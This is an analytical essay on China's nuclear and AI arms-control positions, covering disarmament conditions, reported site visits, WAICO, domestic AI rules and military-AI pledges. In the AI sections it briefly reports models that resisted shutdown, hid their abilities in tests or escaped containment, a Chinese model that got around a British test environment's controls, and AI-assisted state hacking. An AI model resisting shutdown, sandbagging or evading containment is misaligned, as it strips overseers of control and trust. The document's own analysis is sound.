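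China's current condition for joining nuclear disarmament does not include a number. Its November 2025 white paper said that all nuclear states should join "when the conditions are ripe". *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control* (Rust, 2025) explains that this means after Russia and the United States have taken "comprehensive, verifiable and irreversible" steps to reduce their arsenals. The American stockpile is already more than 80% smaller than in 1982. China can fairly reply that thousands of warheads remain and that the United States could build more. But without a figure, nobody can say when Russia and the United States have done enough, so China never has to choose between joining and openly going back on its offer.

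### The 2020 invitation and the 2023 talks

President Trump first proposed three-way talks with China and Russia in 2019. China has turned them down repeatedly and proposed a no-first-use agreement instead, according to Arms Control Today's *Trump, Xi, Putin Failing to Tackle the Nuclear Threat* (2026).

The best-known refusal came in June 2020, when the United States invited China to Vienna, where American and Russian officials were discussing what should follow New START. China stayed away, and Marshall Billingslea, the American envoy, posted a photograph of empty seats with Chinese flags in front of them. A few weeks later Fu Cong, then head of arms control at the Chinese foreign ministry, said that China would join the talks the next day if the United States reduced its nuclear arsenal to China's level, but that he knew this would not happen.

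Fu's condition would have required the United States to scrap about 94% of its warheads. China's arsenal has since grown, so the United States would now have to scrap about 83% to match China's estimated 620 warheads, or about 73% if China reached 1,000. No American government would agree to any of these cuts, but Fu's condition at least gave outsiders something to measure.

China did agree to bilateral talks with the United States, and officials met in Washington in November 2023. The Americans said they were seeking practical steps to reduce risk, not a ceiling on warheads. China did not follow up and blamed American arms transfers to Taiwan, as Arms Control Today's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports.

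This matches what China has long argued about crises, though it can look like an excuse, since a sale of weapons to Taiwan is no reason for two governments not to warn each other about missile launches. According to Rust, China thinks preventing a crisis matters more than managing one, and in the white paper China called it hypocritical to stoke crises and then ask for measures to reduce nuclear risk. American officials heard much the same in 1965, when China insisted on settling the Taiwan issue first. But this approach means China stops talking when relations are bad, which is when the two governments most need ways to avoid a misunderstanding.

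China will take some of these steps on its own terms. Under a 2009 agreement, China and Russia notify each other before launching certain ballistic missiles. In September 2024, two months after suspending the talks with Washington, China gave the United States advance notice of a long-range missile test over the Pacific. It was not obliged to give that notice and can withhold it next time.

### The reported site visits

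When New START expired in February 2026, Trump's advisers called for multilateral talks that would include China. Trump raised the idea with Xi Jinping at their summit on 24 September. The White House said he had "advocated for trilateral arms control negotiations", but the Chinese summary of the meeting did not mention the idea, according to Arms Control Today.

Lower-ranking officials had meanwhile been talking quietly. American officials told the Wall Street Journal that they had discussed China's arsenal with their Chinese counterparts, along with an American allegation that China set off a nuclear explosion equivalent to ten tons of TNT in June 2020. An explosion that size would have roughly 1/1,500 the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, and distant sensors struggle to tell such small explosions from other events. In May, France, Britain and the United States had proposed that the five nuclear-weapon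 states discuss better ways to detect tests of any size.

Atwood and Winkie (2026), in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*, reported on 6 October that the Trump administration was pushing for such visits. CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026), summarising CNN's reporting, cited a source who said China had raised the idea first. These accounts are compatible if the two governments wanted to see different things. According to Arms Control Today's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026), the Americans had discussed visits to test sites, while China had proposed visits to weapons laboratories. A summary published in China stressed that the contacts were informal and preliminary, and took place mostly around meetings of the five nuclear-weapon states.

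Asked on 9 October whether the report was correct and whether China was open to such visits, the Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said only, "The relevant report is not true", according to the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on October 9, 2026* (2026). She did not say which part of the report was untrue or answer the second question. On the same day, senior Chinese officials told Arms Control Today that they had not proposed reciprocal visits. Their denial is narrower than Mao's, and does not rule out that the Americans proposed the visits or that someone raised the idea informally.

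The idea is more plausible than the denial suggests. Scientists from American and Chinese weapons laboratories visited each other in the 1990s, until American accusations of Chinese espionage ended the exchanges. China could host a laboratory visit without revealing how many warheads it has or where it keeps them, the secrets it cares most about. Visits to test sites would be more useful to the Americans, particularly if they could leave instruments behind, but a tour in 2026 might not settle what happened in 2020.

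The prospects got worse that week. On 8 October, Christopher Yeaw, a US assistant secretary of state, repeated the allegation about the 2020 test at a public UN event and argued that inspectors and sensors could not verify a complete ban on tests. His government advertised the event by calling the norm against testing "an illusion created by an unverifiable treaty". Several diplomats called his presentation confrontational. A public accusation was an odd way to ask for visits, although the Americans have a good reason to want them if they believe that outsiders cannot detect very small tests.

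### The Shenzhen dialogue

In mid-October Trump said that the United States was consulting China and Russia about denuclearisation. Mao Ning replied for China on 16 October that the United States should first fulfil its "special and primary responsibility" to disarm. She said that China's forces were much smaller than the American and Russian ones, and that asking China to join disarmament talks at this stage was unfair, unreasonable and impossible.

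A month later, on 19 November, presidents Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and promised to "conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation of nuclear weapons". Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported that they gave no date for the dialogue and did not mention treaty negotiations. Wang Yi, the Chinese foreign minister, said that working-level officials would stay in contact. Putin said that nobody would be forced to comply with the summit's decisions.

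China has agreed to talk about risk and to repeat that nobody can win a nuclear war, but it has not agreed to numerical limits, data exchanges or inspections. The three-way dialogue had not begun by early December, and there is no public sign that any American or Chinese official has visited the other country's nuclear sites under the reported plan.

Arms Control Today points out that Xi did not repeat in Shenzhen that the United States and Russia must make deep cuts before China will negotiate. This is only slight evidence of a change, because his statement was short and made for a ceremonial occasion, and two Chinese officials had restated the policy only five weeks earlier.

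That morning, Trump told Fox News that when he asked the Chinese to stop building, they asked whether he would cut 2,000 American weapons. That would be 54% of the American stockpile, close to the half that China asked for in 1982. No Chinese official is known to have confirmed the exchange, and Trump may have been making up an example. If China did name a number, that would be its most useful statement on the subject in years, because the United States could make a counter-offer.

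### What a fair limit would look like

China's view that the largest arsenals should shrink first has some support. In 1978 the UN General Assembly agreed by consensus that the states with the most important arsenals had a special responsibility for nuclear disarmament. But the same sentence assigned a responsibility to all nuclear-weapon states, as does Article VI of the NPT.

The gap in size is also closing. The American stockpile was about 17 times the size of China's in 2020 and is now about six times its size, while Russia's is about seven times its size. The Chinese phrase that Mao used can mean that two things are not of the same order of magnitude. If that means a factor of ten, it was true of the American and Chinese stockpiles in 2020 but is not true now. China also has more warheads than Britain and France combined, so an argument that the countries with the largest stockpiles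 should go first no longer puts China last.

The charge of unfairness is harder to dismiss, because the United States seems never to have said publicly what ceiling it wants for China. New START limited warheads on deployed missiles, and China had about 34 such warheads in January 2026. If China had joined on equal terms, the treaty would have approved a build-up to about 45 times that number. A freeze on total stockpiles would instead make China's inferiority permanent, at a sixth of the American number. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 also set unequal limits, allowing Japan three tons of battleship for every five allowed to Britain and the United States each. Japan resented the ratio and withdrew in the 1930s.

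One possible compromise is a lower ceiling for the two larger states and a separate ceiling for China, set above its current arsenal. Negotiators could also begin by exchanging data and leave ceilings for later. Because China refuses to start talks, Washington does not have to decide whether to offer anything of this kind, and China cannot find out whether it would.

### Openness about intentions

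Li Chijiang, China's disarmament ambassador, told a UN committee on 16 October 2026 that openness about nuclear weapons should increase trust. He said each state should practise it voluntarily and in a way that suits its own circumstances, because no single model fits everyone. In present conditions, he argued, openness about intentions and policy has the most practical value. He said China follows a strategy of self-defence and will not use nuclear weapons first, and he called this the most practically valuable transparency measure.

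Li is right that a government cannot judge whom to fear from numbers alone. Britain has several times as many warheads as North Korea, but American officials worry about North Korea. Even with a complete list of China's warheads, they would not know whether Xi would use one to avoid losing a war over Taiwan.

But Americans trust Britain because of a long alliance, and because they can follow British politics and see much of what the British armed forces do, not because of anything Britain has said about its intentions. Li offers the no-first-use pledge as evidence of China's intentions, when the doubt is about whether the pledge is true. He gave governments that doubted it no new evidence, and a government that already believed him would not need the reassurance.

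The voluntary part has a similar weakness, since a state that chooses what to show will tend to show what suits it. In March 2026 China took ambassadors from nearly 20 countries to the 816 plant near Chongqing, a vast underground plutonium plant that it abandoned unfinished in the 1980s. Tourists have been going there since 2010. The visit was a friendly gesture, but the ambassadors learned nothing from it about China's present forces.

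### How much secrecy protects

China's better argument for keeping numbers and locations secret is that a small force has to hide to survive. Rust explains that this is why China has seen most risk-reduction measures as harmful. China has already promised not to strike first, so it reasons that such measures would not change its intentions and would only make its missiles easier to destroy.

For example, suppose an attacker destroys 90% of the missiles it can locate and none of the others. If China has 20 missiles, roughly the number of DF-5s it reportedly had in the late 1990s, and the attacker has located them all, 2 survive. If China has hidden half, the attacker destroys 9 of the 10 it can find, and 11 survive.

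| Missiles before the attack | Survivors if the attacker locates all | Survivors if half are hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 11 |
| 200 | 20 | 110 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 550 |

Hiding half the force multiplies the number of missiles that survive an attack by five and a half, whatever the size of the force, but a state with a small force needs secrecy more. If ten surviving missiles are enough to deter an attack, a state with 20 has to hide at least nine of them, while a state with 100 has enough even if the attacker locates every one.

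The argument therefore weakens as China's force grows, though how fast depends on the other side's weapons. If American missile defences could stop 60 missiles, China would need 70 to survive an attack for ten to land. If it hid none and the attacker destroyed 90% of them, it would have to start with 700. This is why Chinese analysts keep bringing up American missile defence, and Trump's Golden Dome programme gives them more reason to. If the attacker could destroy 99% of the missiles it located instead of 90%, even a force of 1,000 would be reduced to ten. But destroying 900 missiles would take at least 900 warheads, about two-thirds of those on American long-range missiles.

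These calculations depend on where the weapons are, which China would not reveal by announcing that it had 620 warheads. A total can still help an attacker when the force is very small. An attacker that has found 18 missiles and knows there are 20 may be willing to risk the last two, whereas one that does not know the total has to worry that 20 more are hidden. Against a force of several hundred, the attacker expects dozens of survivors anyway, so uncertainty about the total adds little deterrence. China therefore has a weak case for hiding its total today, though it had a reasonable one in 1995.

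China's case for hiding the locations of its nuclear weapons depends on the type of weapon. Commercial satellites have already photographed the silo fields, so China can only conceal which silos hold missiles. It has much more to lose by revealing where its mobile launchers and submarines are, and no sensible agreement would require it to report their positions daily. New START inspectors visited Russian bases that had mobile missiles, but Russia could still move the missiles out in a crisis.

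Rust even suggests that greater openness might be a bad sign, because China could be moving away from a defensive posture if it gave up its secrecy. The argument has some merit, since a state with a force too big to destroy can safely reveal it. But a state planning a surprise attack would also want secrecy, so outsiders can infer very little from secrecy about whether a state's posture is defensive.

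Wu Riqiang, a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, is more hopeful about the growth of China's arsenal. In a 2025 article that Rust cites, Wu argues that China may soon feel sure enough of its arsenal to discuss reducing risks. The Shenzhen dialogue fits that prediction, as would the laboratory visits if China did propose them. The white paper fits it less well, since China still gave no warhead total. China may need more time to feel secure, or it may have reasons for secrecy that have little to do with survival.

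### Zhao on the fear of first use

Tong Zhao suggests other reasons in *China and America Are Courting Nuclear Catastrophe* (Foreign Affairs, 2026). Zhao writes that Chinese leaders expect a stronger arsenal to make American officials treat China as a peer and leave its core interests alone. The United States has been more careful about Taiwan since Trump returned to office, and Beijing takes this as proof that the approach works. Xi's purges have also left generals afraid to support anything as politically risky as arms control. If Zhao is right, China would dislike a ceiling even if it exposed no missiles to attack.

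Zhao sees a danger in China and the United States each expecting the other to strike first with nuclear weapons if it is losing a conventional war, though he does not think either is planning to strike first. Chinese strategists believe that China is gaining the advantage in conventional weapons in East Asia, and worry that the United States would turn to nuclear weapons to avoid losing. American officials are less confident in China's ability to invade Taiwan, and worry that China would turn to nuclear weapons if the invasion failed.

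The two governments also describe American policy differently, as Zhao explains in the Carnegie Endowment's *Untangling the Nuclear Knot* (September 2026). The United States sees its attempts to limit the damage an enemy could do as sensible, while China sees them as preparations to fight and win a nuclear war. An ability to destroy Chinese missiles before launch would limit damage to American cities, but a first strike would also require it, so no statement of purpose is likely to settle the disagreement.

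China makes the problem worse by refusing to say how many of its DF-26 missiles have nuclear roles. According to Zhao in Foreign Affairs, American experts often assume that most of them do, and so make very high estimates of what China could do in a regional war. They also worry about actions that China could claim were not "use", such as a nuclear test in wartime or an explosion high in the atmosphere that disabled equipment without killing anyone.

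Zhao doubts that a no-first-use agreement would be credible enough to fix this. Zhao would first have the two governments discuss which changes each would need to see in the other's forces and deployments before believing a no-first-use promise. Meanwhile, the United States would put more emphasis in its public policy on preventing any nuclear use, and China would reveal more about its shorter-range nuclear forces. Later, the United States could limit the nuclear weapons it deploys in the Asia-Pacific in exchange for China limiting its comparable missiles.

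The conversation would suit China better than most American requests have, because it would begin with first use, China's preferred subject. It would also test China's sincerity while requiring the United States to give up little. If Chinese officials refused to discuss what would make their pledge believable, that would damage the pledge more than their refusal to join talks on numbers.

The trade would be harder because China would be limiting weapons it already has in return for limits on weapons the United States has yet to deploy. The United States has kept no nuclear weapons on land in Asia since it withdrew them from South Korea in 1991, and the new sea-launched nuclear missile it is developing is still years from service. Inspectors would also have to tell a nuclear DF-26 from a conventional one, which nobody can do from a satellite photograph, and China benefits from that uncertainty.

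China could take the smaller step of stating how many DF-26 launchers have nuclear missions. A single number would not help anyone find a launcher. If it was well below what the Americans assume, it might reassure them a little, although without inspections they would have to trust that it was true.

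## China's proposals for international AI governance

Sun Xiaobo, the diplomat who called for a no-first-use treaty in 2024, is also the Chinese foreign ministry's senior official for AI, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). China asks for less in its AI proposals than in its nuclear ones. Inspectors cannot verify a no-first-use pledge, but it prohibits one specific act, and the whole world would notice a breach. China's AI proposals contain no comparable prohibition, for China or anyone else.

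### The main texts

The table lists what China asks for in each text, who has to comply, whether there is a measurable threshold, and who would check compliance. The last two rows are domestic measures, included for contrast.

| Text | What China asks for | Who has to comply | Threshold | Who would check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative (2023) | UN talks on an international institution | Nobody | None | Not stated |
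| Global AI Governance Action Plan (2025) | A shared safety framework | Nobody | None | Not stated |
| Arms control white paper, AI section (2025) | Human control of weapons, no AI arms race | China, by its own word | None | Not stated |
| Agreement on the World AI Cooperation Organization (2026) | Training, common standards, shared technology | States that ratify | None announced | No inspectors announced |
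| Xi Jinping's Shanghai speech (2026) | Monitoring and early warning | Nobody | None | Apparently each government |
| Registration and security assessment | Tests before public release | Companies serving the Chinese public | Yes | Chinese regulators |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 (2026) | Advice on risks and safeguards | Nobody | Recommendations only | Not stated |

In the 2023 initiative, the foreign ministry supported "discussions within the United Nations framework to establish an international institution to govern AI". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that fears AI could wipe out humanity, quotes the passage in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). The ministry also favoured tests matched to a system's level of risk, but did not define the levels or say who would run the tests. It was more direct in criticising countries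 that put up technological barriers to other countries' AI development. That complaint applied mainly to the United States, which restricts exports of advanced chips to China.

Premier Li Qiang presented the action plan in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. China again asked for "a widely recognized safety governance framework", and Li said countries should form one "as soon as possible" but set no date. A government could endorse both texts without changing anything it or its companies were doing.

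The white paper of November 2025 comes closest to a promise about China's own conduct. In it, China's State Council Information Office wrote that China "does not and will not engage in any AI arms race". The office made the same promise about nuclear weapons and defined neither kind of race. It also wrote that China develops its military AI in line with "global military revolution trends", so what China builds depends partly on what other countries build. The same dependence weakens China's promise to keep its nuclear forces at the "minimum level".

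China was more specific about other weapons elsewhere in the paper. On weapons in space, it pointed to a draft treaty that it and Russia submitted in 2008 and updated in 2014. On the chemical weapons that Japan abandoned in China, it asked the international inspection body to strengthen "supervision, and verification" of Japan's work to destroy them. For military AI, it offered no draft treaty and asked only for a "governance framework based on broad consensus".

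Xi used stronger language in his speech of 17 July 2026, saying that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". He called for "technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems" to keep AI under human control. *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026) reports that the Chinese government had used almost the same words in guidelines for its domestic "AI Plus" programme, which promotes AI across the economy. Xi was therefore probably recommending that each government set up such systems at home, rather than proposing that countries monitor one another.

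### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Only one of China's proposals has produced an international body. Li proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation based in Shanghai. Its aim is to promote cooperation and guide AI development in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction".

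The first countries to sign the WAICO agreement included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Eight more signed at the end of July, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By 9 November China counted 38 founding members. The United States is not one of them, so WAICO's decisions would not apply to Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

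China's legislature voted on 6 November to ratify the agreement, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). China was the first country to do so. Its foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said three days later that China would keep working to get the organisation running and would focus on practical cooperation with developing countries.

The Greek international law professor Magliveras (2026) explains that the agreement creates a Secretariat and a Council that takes decisions. Two-thirds of the members make a quorum. The Council must seek consensus, but if every effort fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide. If all 38 countries ratify, 26 could hold a meeting and 18 votes could carry a decision. China would have a great deal of influence as founder and host, but the other members could outvote it.

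China's state broadcaster reported three priorities for the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization: training people and sharing technology with developing countries, matching countries that need AI with countries that can supply it, and supporting the UN's role in AI governance. The broadcaster also reported that membership would not place "unnecessary" constraints on a country's AI development. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a group of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities, adds common technical standards and support for open-source software. None of these official accounts mentions a limit on AI systems, a duty to report on them or a right to inspect them.

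A contributor to Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, had hoped that China's 2025 proposal would be the starting point for a body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would harmonise safety standards and "monitor compliance". That agency's inspectors work in its secretariat, so WAICO's simple structure would not prevent it from having inspectors too. But WAICO's members have accepted no limits for inspectors to check.

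Like WAICO, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) did not start with inspection as its main role. Governments founded it in 1957, largely to spread civilian nuclear technology, and it took on its main inspection work only after they agreed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. WAICO could also take on inspections later, but the IAEA had the United States and the Soviet Union as members from the start.

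WAICO also differs from what China first suggested. In 2023 China wanted talks within the UN about an institution, and in the 2025 white paper it rejected attempts to replace the UN as a platform, but it then founded WAICO outside the UN. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, did not appear to object. He attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

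### Rules inside China

Inside China, the government does set thresholds for AI and check compliance. It has kept a register of algorithms since 2022, as Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment points out in The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026). Since August 2023, companies have also had to complete a security assessment and file their algorithms with the cyberspace regulator if they offer the Chinese public a generative AI service that could sway public opinion. Under a 2024 technical standard, testers ask the model at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable.

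That is a kind of numerical limit, but it mostly applies to what a model says. The standard's first category of unacceptable answers is political and includes calls to overthrow the state. The 2023 rules also exempt models that a company does not offer to the public. A laboratory could therefore build a very powerful model for its own research without the assessment, even though the model might escape human control there.

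Wang says that regulators shifted their attention this year from the content AI generates to the actions it takes. In May 2026 the cyberspace regulator and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by their agents, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The Straits Times reports that the guidelines list "operational loss of control" among the risks.

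The AI Safety Governance Framework covers that risk at more length, but it is only advisory. The first edition, from September 2024, says it cannot be ruled out that a future AI will acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. An update a year later added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. Version 3.0, from the Chinese standards committee TC260, came out on 14 September 2026. It says AI has shown a trend towards "recursive self-improvement", meaning that AI systems help to build better ones. According to MIRI, it also covers reports of models that resisted shutdown, hid their abilities during tests or broke out of containment.

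### What foreigners can check

None of these measures gives a foreign government the right to check anything. The regulator publishes the names of registered services, so foreigners can see that a company has registered a service but not how its model did in the tests. Chinese standards allow but do not require developers to hire third parties to assess their models.

Foreigners can learn more from the models themselves. Several leading Chinese companies release their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone with enough computing power can run and test them. In 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights. The Straits Times reports that in August the model got around the controls of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. British officials thus discovered worrying behavior in a Chinese system without an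 agreement with China. They could not test a Chinese missile this way, and they would need the company's permission to test most leading American models like this.

But a company that publishes weights can stop at any time. The weights of one model reveal nothing about unreleased models, military systems or how much computing power the company has. Publishing weights also creates a danger, because anyone who downloads a model can modify it with little oversight.

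### China's answer to calls for a slowdown

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a "worldwide pacing of the frontier", which would deliberately slow work on the most powerful models, and said it would "require cooperation with China". Asked on 15 September about American technology leaders' calls to slow down, Guo neither accepted nor rejected the idea. He said that no country or company could develop effective solutions alone, and that governments should "promptly strengthen safeguards" to keep AI under control (Xinhua, *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism*, 2026). He also mentioned that China had released Framework 3.0 the day before.

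In another response to Amodei's plan, the ministry warned more sharply that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance. Global Times, a state newspaper, called Anthropic's proposal a "Cold War" tactic. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research company Omdia, told reporters that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies. That judgement is probably right, but it goes further than the ministry did.

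China had reason to be wary. The News International notes that Amodei also wanted to keep "democracies' AI lead over autocracies as large as possible" and to continue restricting chip exports. On those terms, China would be agreeing to stay behind, much as a freeze on nuclear stockpiles would leave it with a sixth of the American total. The proposal also came from a company, not the American government, so China had no official offer to consider. President Trump called fears of extinction from AI a "hoax" that same month.

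Even so, Guo could have said what kind of slowdown China would accept, but did not. In 2020 Fu Cong had said China would join nuclear talks if the United States first cut its arsenal to China's size. An equivalent condition for AI might be that American companies pause until Chinese ones catch up. Two days before Guo's statement, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, had written that advanced American models could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure. A government with that fear might want those models slowed down, but Chen called for stronger security in China instead.

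### Outside testing and independent oversight

On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They committed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common risk limits, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). China did not sign, but neither did the United States, Google or Meta, so China's absence is weak evidence about its particular objections.

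The words "where appropriate" would have given China wide discretion, and its own standards already allow for outside assessors. Accepting foreign assessors with access to unreleased models would have been a bigger step. The Straits Times reports that China, unlike Anthropic, has not proposed independent monitors inside AI companies.

Two weeks after the Paris Call, Guterres asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. China has been asking for a global framework since at least 2025, and Guo had said in September that China "always supports" the UN as the main channel for governing AI. But China has not asked for independent oversight in any of the five international texts. WAICO as it stands would not provide it, because its Council consists of member governments.

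### The hopeful reading

MIRI argues that China has signalled since at least 2017 that it is willing to engage on global AI governance. Its collection, updated on 13 October 2026, has 13 entries. Eight quote or describe statements by Chinese officials or state bodies, or a declaration that China signed. The other five concern Chinese scholars and the AI safety institute that some of them lead. These scholars may influence the government, but they cannot commit it to anything. One of them, Yi Zeng, told the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction.

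The official statements show that senior leaders take loss of control seriously. Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the UN, said in 2023 that people must keep "the ability to press the stop button at critical moments". Ding Xuexiang, a vice-premier, warned at Davos in January 2025 about "reckless competition among countries". The best evidence in the collection is Framework 3.0, because TC260 wrote it mainly to guide Chinese developers. The leaked missile textbook of 2004 is good evidence about the nuclear pledge for a similar reason, although the textbook, unlike the framework, was secret.

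The officials MIRI quotes express concern about AI's dangers, but none offers to cap anything or admit a foreign inspector. Zhang did not say who would control the stop button or what would count as a critical moment. MIRI also left out Guo's reply to the calls for a slowdown and the ministry's complaint about fearmongering, though both came weeks before the update. Because MIRI was listing promising signs, its list cannot show how they weigh against the discouraging ones.

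In The News International, the researcher Gabriel Wagner makes the more modest claim that Amodei and the Chinese government have more common ground "than people might assume". The texts support this, as both sides describe AI that improves itself and slips out of control, and both want safeguards. They disagree about whether to slow down and who should decide.

### The sceptical reading

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue against AI arms control in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, written for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank. They argue that China wants a treaty because it intends to cheat. In their view, American courts would enforce the treaty against American companies, while the Communist Party would let Chinese companies ignore it. They add that China trails in the best models and the chips to run them, so it would gain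 by slowing everyone else down.

If that were China's plan, Amodei's proposal would have been a good opportunity. The head of a leading American company was offering to slow down, and China could have praised the offer and promised to join. Instead the ministry complained about fearmongering. China doesn't ask anyone to slow down in any of its five texts either. Chinese officials may have been unwilling to accept even a nominal limit or thought the offer would not lead to anything, but neither explanation fits a government eager for arms control.

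Dodge and Hochberg also write that both China's action plan and the American plan of July 2025 treat AI as something that arms control could count and cap. This is wrong about China's plan, which contains no counts or caps. They disclose that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the section containing this mistake. The lack of counts or caps also makes the charge of cheating premature, since China has not proposed an obligation specific enough for anyone to break.

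They are more persuasive about what China gains from cooperation. They expect China to use WAICO to spread technology to itself and its allies and to shape the rules in its favour. The organisation's announced work fits this expectation well, since it emphasises common standards, open-source software and Chinese help for developing countries. China's repeated complaints about technological barriers also fit, because the easiest way for China to catch up would be to buy better chips. Developing countries may still benefit, since a government that wants influence can also provide useful training.

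They also point to China's conduct. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers sponsored by the Chinese state had used its software to attack about 30 targets, with the AI doing 80% to 90% of the work. About four of the intrusions succeeded. The attacks are a reason to doubt that China's calls for responsible use of AI will lead it to limit its own use, although they did not break any promise in its AI texts.

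Mokry (2025) makes a milder criticism in *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda*, an analysis of the white paper. Mokry thinks China is selectively open to look responsible "without accepting symmetric constraints", and expects it to be assertive in new fields such as AI but remain guarded about nuclear weapons. So far China has been active on AI without accepting limits on AI either. But the United States has not offered it symmetric constraints on AI, so nobody knows whether China would refuse them.

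Dodge and Hochberg draw a historical warning from Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that led to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Some of the technology it supplied and the people it trained ended up in weapons programmes. India's first nuclear explosive, for example, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. WAICO could spread dangerous abilities in the same way, but it would add less to the risk than Atoms for Peace did, because its members can already download Kimi K3, whereas a country in the 1950s could not get a reactor without a supplier.

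## Pledges of human control over military AI

At UN talks in Geneva in April 2018, China said it wanted to negotiate a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons. It was the first of the five NPT nuclear states to support one. Unlike China's general texts on AI governance, the ban would forbid a specific act, so it resembles the no-first-use pledge more closely than anything else China has proposed on AI.

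### The weapons China would ban

In its 2018 position paper for the talks, China listed five characteristics of the weapons it had in mind. They are powerful enough to kill, they operate without human intervention throughout the task, and nobody can stop them once they have started. They kill and maim whatever the conditions or targets, and they learn from their surroundings, expanding their abilities in ways that exceed human expectations.

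If a weapon must have all five characteristics in China's definition, hardly any will qualify. Many governments would call a drone autonomous if it flew to an area, picked out tanks and attacked them without human approval. China's definition would exclude that drone if the operator could recall it, if it attacked only tanks, or if its software stayed the same during the mission. Few armies would want a weapon that met the whole definition, and the laws of war already forbid attacks that don't distinguish between soldiers and civilians. China wrote that the definition should not be limited to the five characteristics, but requiring a sixth would make the ban even narrower.

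In a second paper in 2022, China used the same five characteristics to describe "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. Acceptable ones could be highly autonomous as long as they stayed under human control and people could suspend them at any time. China did not set a minimum level of human control.

China's 2018 offer also covered only use, so a state could develop, build and store these weapons without breaking the ban. In 2016 China had suggested modelling a treaty on the 1995 protocol on blinding laser weapons, which has the same gap. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had it too, and countries built up large stocks of poison gas under it. Governments closed the gap for chemical weapons only in 1993, with a convention that banned the weapons themselves and created an inspectorate.

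China has run little risk of having to sign a ban on autonomous weapons, because the Geneva talks work by consensus and both the United States and Russia have opposed a treaty. Russia likewise runs little risk of having to sign China's proposed no-first-use treaty when it praises it. In December 2023 the UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4. The United States voted for it and China abstained, although the resolution did little more than ask for a report.

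### The summits at The Hague, Seoul and A Coruña

Outside the UN, governments have held three summits on responsible military AI. None of the resulting documents is legally binding.

| Summit | What the document contains | Countries endorsing it | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | A general call for responsible use | More than 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | A "blueprint for action", including human control over nuclear use | About 60 of 100 attending | Yes | No |
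| A Coruña, February 2026 | 20 principles on oversight, testing and command | 35 of 85 attending | No | No |

China endorsed the vaguest of the three documents and declined the two more specific ones. It does not seem to have given a detailed reason for refusing in Seoul. According to GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024), the White House had already disclosed that China would not commit to leaving decisions about nuclear weapons to humans. Tarun Chhabra, an American official, had said that summer that every country should make that commitment.

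The A Coruña principles affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encouraged clear chains of command. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) reports that they also called for countries to share information about national oversight, but only "where consistent with national security". Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. Others hesitated because of tension between the United States and its European allies. The United States refused to endorse the principles after a change of president. China also refused, as it had in Seoul.

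Li Chijiang, now China's disarmament ambassador, led its delegation. According to the foreign ministry summary in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, Li said "relevant weapon systems" should always remain under human control, without specifying which ones. In the summary, the ministry also repeated the 2025 white paper's promise to stay out of any AI arms race and said China would "maintain policy transparency", which resembles the transparency of intentions China offers on nuclear weapons.

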